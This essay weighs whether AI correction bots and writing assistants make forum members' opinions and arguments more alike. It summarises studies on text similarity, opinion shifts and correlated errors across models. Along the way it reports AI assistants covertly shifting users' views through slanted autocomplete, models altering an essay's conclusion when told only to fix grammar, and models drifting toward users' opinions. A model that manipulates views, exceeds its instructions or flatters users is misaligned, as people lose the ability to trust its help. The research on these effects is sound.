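Converging opinions may be a sign that people are better informed. In a deliberative poll, a cross-section of the public reads balanced material and discusses an issue before answering questions about it. *DeliberationBench* (2026) found that changes of opinion after 4,088 conversations with language models were associated with those in earlier deliberative polls. This comparison is a better test than whether people agree more than they used to, though it doesn't prove that the new opinions are right.

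### How researchers measure sameness

The simplest measure of similarity in wording is the share of all the different words in two texts that appear in both. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote with and without an AI suggestion on the screen. The suggestion raised this overlap between their text and the AI's from 9.3% to 10.8%. Similarity in meaning also rose, but not significantly.

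To compare meanings, researchers usually turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that software calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing to do with each other. For a thread of *n* posts, researchers average over every pair:

average similarity = 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) × the sum of the similarities of all pairs

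Suppose three members answer the burglary post. Two quote the police figures, and the third describes a visit to the hostel. If the pairs of replies score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 for similarity, the average is 0.6. If the third member also quotes the figures and every pair scores 0.9, the average is 0.9.

These scores mean little without a comparison group. Essays by students without access to AI averaged 0.788 in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), whereas human Reddit threads averaged 0.225 in Chakraborty, You and Banerjee's *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026). The task, the length of the texts and the software all affect the score, so the students were not necessarily more conformist. Embeddings can also hide disagreement. "Break-ins rose after the hostel opened" and "break-ins fell after the hostel opened" would probably score as very similar.

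Researchers can tell whether opinions have become more alike by measuring the spread of people's answers. If a correction lowers everybody's belief in a rumour by ten points, the average changes but people differ as much as before. Most experiments on AI and opinion report only the average. To compare people's reasoning, researchers can count the different arguments people use or sort the arguments into types, such as statistics and personal experience.

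### How varied are the models' own answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models repeat themselves and one another. The researchers gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, repeating each request 50 times per model. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

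Those figures look less dramatic beside a more suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their reference point, and these have a similarity of only about 0.11. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

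Neither team measured how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may just be reproducing a common human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that a language model had written most of them.

Researchers have compared AI output with human output on other tasks. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI-generated ideas were less varied than human ones in all five datasets it examined, by 0.4 to 5.5 standard deviations. But variety matters more in brainstorming than in correcting a false claim about burglaries, which has fewer good answers. If two models both cite the police figures, their replies may be alike because both are right.

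### Writing with a model's help

People who write with AI seem to produce a narrower range of ideas as a group. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, puts the drop at 0.86 standard deviations, but that figure is based on only six estimates from creative tasks.

Essays are closer to forum posts. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use a language model however they liked. The 27 who had the model write much of the essay took a neutral position 69% more often than people without access, and used more statistics and expert opinion. The other 28, who mostly asked for information or advice or didn't use the model at all, wrote essays much like the control group's.

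The participants chose how heavily to use the model, so the comparison isn't randomised. Those without firm opinions may have been the most willing to let it write for them. When researchers compare everyone who had access with everyone who didn't, the effect can disappear. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, access to AI changed the similarity of students' essays by 0.003, and there was still no significant difference in essays they wrote without AI a week later.

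Abdulhai and colleagues avoided the problem of self-selection in a second test. They had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students had made small revisions that went in many directions, while the models made larger ones that pushed the essays in a common direction. The models sometimes changed an essay's conclusion even when told to correct only the grammar.

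The same paper has the best evidence on reasoning in a real community with its own standards of evidence. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 9,000 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, each with one review that detection software classed as human and one that it classed as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews paid less attention to clarity and significance and more to reproducibility and scalability. They also gave scores a point higher on average. If such reviews became the norm, researchers would learn to write papers that meet different expectations.

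### Assistants that take a side

A writing assistant can also change what its users believe. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, an early experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that favoured one answer shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

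Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes a follow-up study of 2,582 people by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and several of the same researchers. While participants typed, the software offered to finish their sentences with arguments for one side of an issue, such as standardised testing. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's side on a five-point scale, a larger shift than among people who read the same arguments as a list. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. Warning people about the bias made no difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

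The researchers had told these assistants to take a side. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), ordinary conversations with a model barely changed people's opinions, but the gap between their opinions and the model's halved, mostly because the model moved towards them. A model that adapts to each person's opinions like this will neither make people's views alike nor correct them.

Models can lean in a consistent direction even without instructions to persuade. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to polish people's posts on contested subjects without changing their meaning. Models from different companies mostly shifted the posts in similar directions, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

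Tsirtsis and colleagues then used a mathematical model to work out what happens when people read one another's edited posts. Suppose opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and average 0.40. The AI mixes each post with its own position of 0.70, giving that position a weight of 10%. One round of editing moves the average post to 0.43. But readers adjust to what they read, and the AI then edits their next posts too. If each person gives a weight of 30% to their original opinion and 70% to other people's edited posts, the average opinion *x* settles where

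*x* = 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × (0.9*x* + 0.1 × 0.70)

which gives about 0.457. The final shift of 0.057 is nearly twice the original nudge. In simulations on real social networks, the shift reached 8.9 times the nudge. These are calculations rather than observations of people, and they mainly track the average, not the spread.

### What happens in discussion threads

Few studies have measured variety in conversations between people. Chakraborty and colleagues had language models continue 120 Reddit discussions and compared the results with the original human comments and with Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write everything.

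| Who wrote the comments | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| People on Reddit | 0.225 |
| Many different AI agents on Moltbook | 0.321 |
| One model playing varied people | 0.458 |
| One model with no assigned character | 0.541 |

In November 2026, 221 American students discussed Thanksgiving in nine online threads, some of which included bots. The bots were much more repetitive than people, but they didn't make the students' posts more alike. The average similarity of the students' posts was 0.40 in threads without bots and 0.30 or 0.31 in threads with them. Students in threads without bots kept returning to football and dinners with friends, while those in threads with bots also brought up games, films and other holidays.

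There were only three threads of each kind, and students in the same thread read one another's posts, so one thread that kept returning to football could explain much of the difference. The bots were also making conversation. In the version with no assigned character, 68% of their posts contained a question, while a bot that posts a verdict on a false claim gives people less to answer.

*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two larger experiments with similar results. Groups of four or five people discussed the use of AI in healthcare, with 1,786 participants in the first study and 2,611 in the second. A bot compared each conversation with a list of arguments the researchers had drawn from a survey of 66 experts. Three times in ten minutes, it raised an argument nobody had mentioned, beginning "Have you considered".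 In the first study, groups with the bot used an average of 16.2 different arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. The second study found a smaller but significant effect overall, and labelling the bot as an AI made no significant difference. However, people in the second study thought discussions with the bot represented different perspectives less well than discussions without it.

Both studies measured variety within a discussion. If every forum's bot draws on the same list, members of each forum could see more arguments than before while the forums become more alike. No study appears to have tested this, or measured whether members' posts become more similar after a forum adds a correction bot.

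### Nine correctors with the same blind spot

Correctors that give the same answers can also make the same mistakes. Suppose nine correctors check each claim, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.09% of the time, because at least five must fail on the same claim. If they are copies of one model and always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single copy.

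An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose all nine fail together on 5% of claims, perhaps because they rely on the same outdated web page, and make their other errors independently.

| Nine correctors, each wrong 10% of the time | Wrong majority verdicts per 10,000 claims |
|---|---|
| All errors independent | 9 |
| All fail together on 5% of claims, other errors independent | About 500 |
| All errors shared | 1,000 |

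The shared blind spot accounts for nearly all the mistakes in the middle row and makes them harder to notice. When correctors disagree, a reader has a reason to check, but nine matching answers look like confirmation. Anyone who does spot the error has to argue against an apparent consensus.

Real models are far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. Using a formula closely related to the design effect for experiments on whole communities, Kohli calculated that the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When the models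 were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

This task isn't fact-checking, and "wrong" meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, who were divided on many of the items. Models that search the web might also make different mistakes. But better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same errors. Such models would make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them could go unchallenged.

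An operator's instructions can also introduce the same slant into the explanations that all of a site's users read. Tsirtsis and colleagues reconstructed the feature on X that has Grok explain a post, and ran it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported the post's position 24 percentage points more often when the post was anti-abortion than when it was pro-choice. The difference was no longer significant after they removed one guideline, which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives".

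### Is one standard answer good or bad for a forum?

Uniform corrections have advantages. If the same claim gets the same answer whoever posts it, members can learn what counts as good support and expect others to know it too, and an epistemic norm depends on such expectations. Uniformity also makes it harder for people to choose the evidence that suits them. If one bot cites burglaries and another cites all reported crime, each side can quote the bot it prefers, much as Republicans and Democrats on X already tend to consult different chatbots.

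The case against machine-written corrections starts with their effect on people whose way of speaking or arguing is unusual in the models' training data. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment with 118 Indian and American writers, in which AI suggestions moved the Indians' writing towards Western styles. The experiment tested writing suggestions, not corrections, but a correction bot with the same bias might treat a dialect as a mistake, much as some hate-speech classifiers mark Black American speech as offensive.

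Minority positions face a similar risk. If a hostel resident writes that thieves have broken in three times and that the police recorded none of it, a bot that relies on official figures would correct the resident as confidently as it corrected the original rumour. Preferring statistics to anecdotes is usually sensible, but this anecdote is evidence of a flaw in the statistics. If every forum runs the same bot, the resident would get the same correction on all of them.

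Critics also worry that people will get less practice at arguing. That is plausible if a bot always answers first, but there is little evidence for it. The students whose essays showed no homogenisation a week later had used AI for only one session, so that result is weak evidence about the effects of reading ready-made corrections for years.

Much of this dispute goes away if a forum standardises only its rules for evidence. Members can share the rule that claims about crime need a source without sharing an approved source, tone or conclusion. The rule is hard to separate from the rest when a single bot delivers them all together.

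### Which remedies preserve variety?

Using several different models helps less than expected. In Kohli's experiment, the nine models together were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Going from five models to nine added the equivalent of only 0.2 of an independent vote. Moltbook's many agents produced more varied threads than one model did, but they also had different interests and chose their own subjects, so the mix of models may not explain the variety.

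Requiring approval from people with different viewpoints, as Community Notes does, brings in human raters whose mistakes should differ from the model's. This can block a slanted note, but it can't add a perspective that nobody has proposed. It also mainly protects disagreements between left and right. The hostel residents' knowledge of unrecorded burglaries doesn't follow that divide, so left- and right-leaning raters could agree on a note that is unfair to the residents.

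Adapting answers to each community could preserve local ways of speaking, but it is easier to vary the wording than the ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that telling a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, and similar instructions, made its answers less similar without significantly increasing the number of different ideas. Chakraborty and colleagues increased the share of characters from under-represented groups in their simulations, which shifted some threads towards new subjects, such as caregiving, but left the overall range the same. Adaptation can also go too far, because models tend to drift towards the person they are talking to. A bot tuned to a forum hostile to refugees might soften the police figures as well as the language.

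Having people write with AI help has the most direct support, though how much depends on the kind of help. People in Abdulhai's trial who used the model for information or advice kept their own positions and style. Grammar corrections were riskier because the models sometimes changed the conclusion too. Sentence completion was riskier still because it shifted the views even of people who rejected every suggestion. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) tested AI tools in discussion threads and found that they got more people to take part, but participants thought less of what the others wrote.

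Mor Naaman, who worked on the sentence-completion experiments, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. A forum could build that order into its software. A member who wants to answer the burglary post would write a reply before the bot offered the police figures, a link and perhaps an argument nobody in the thread had raised. The member would decide what to add, and Anna would read an objection in a neighbour's own words.
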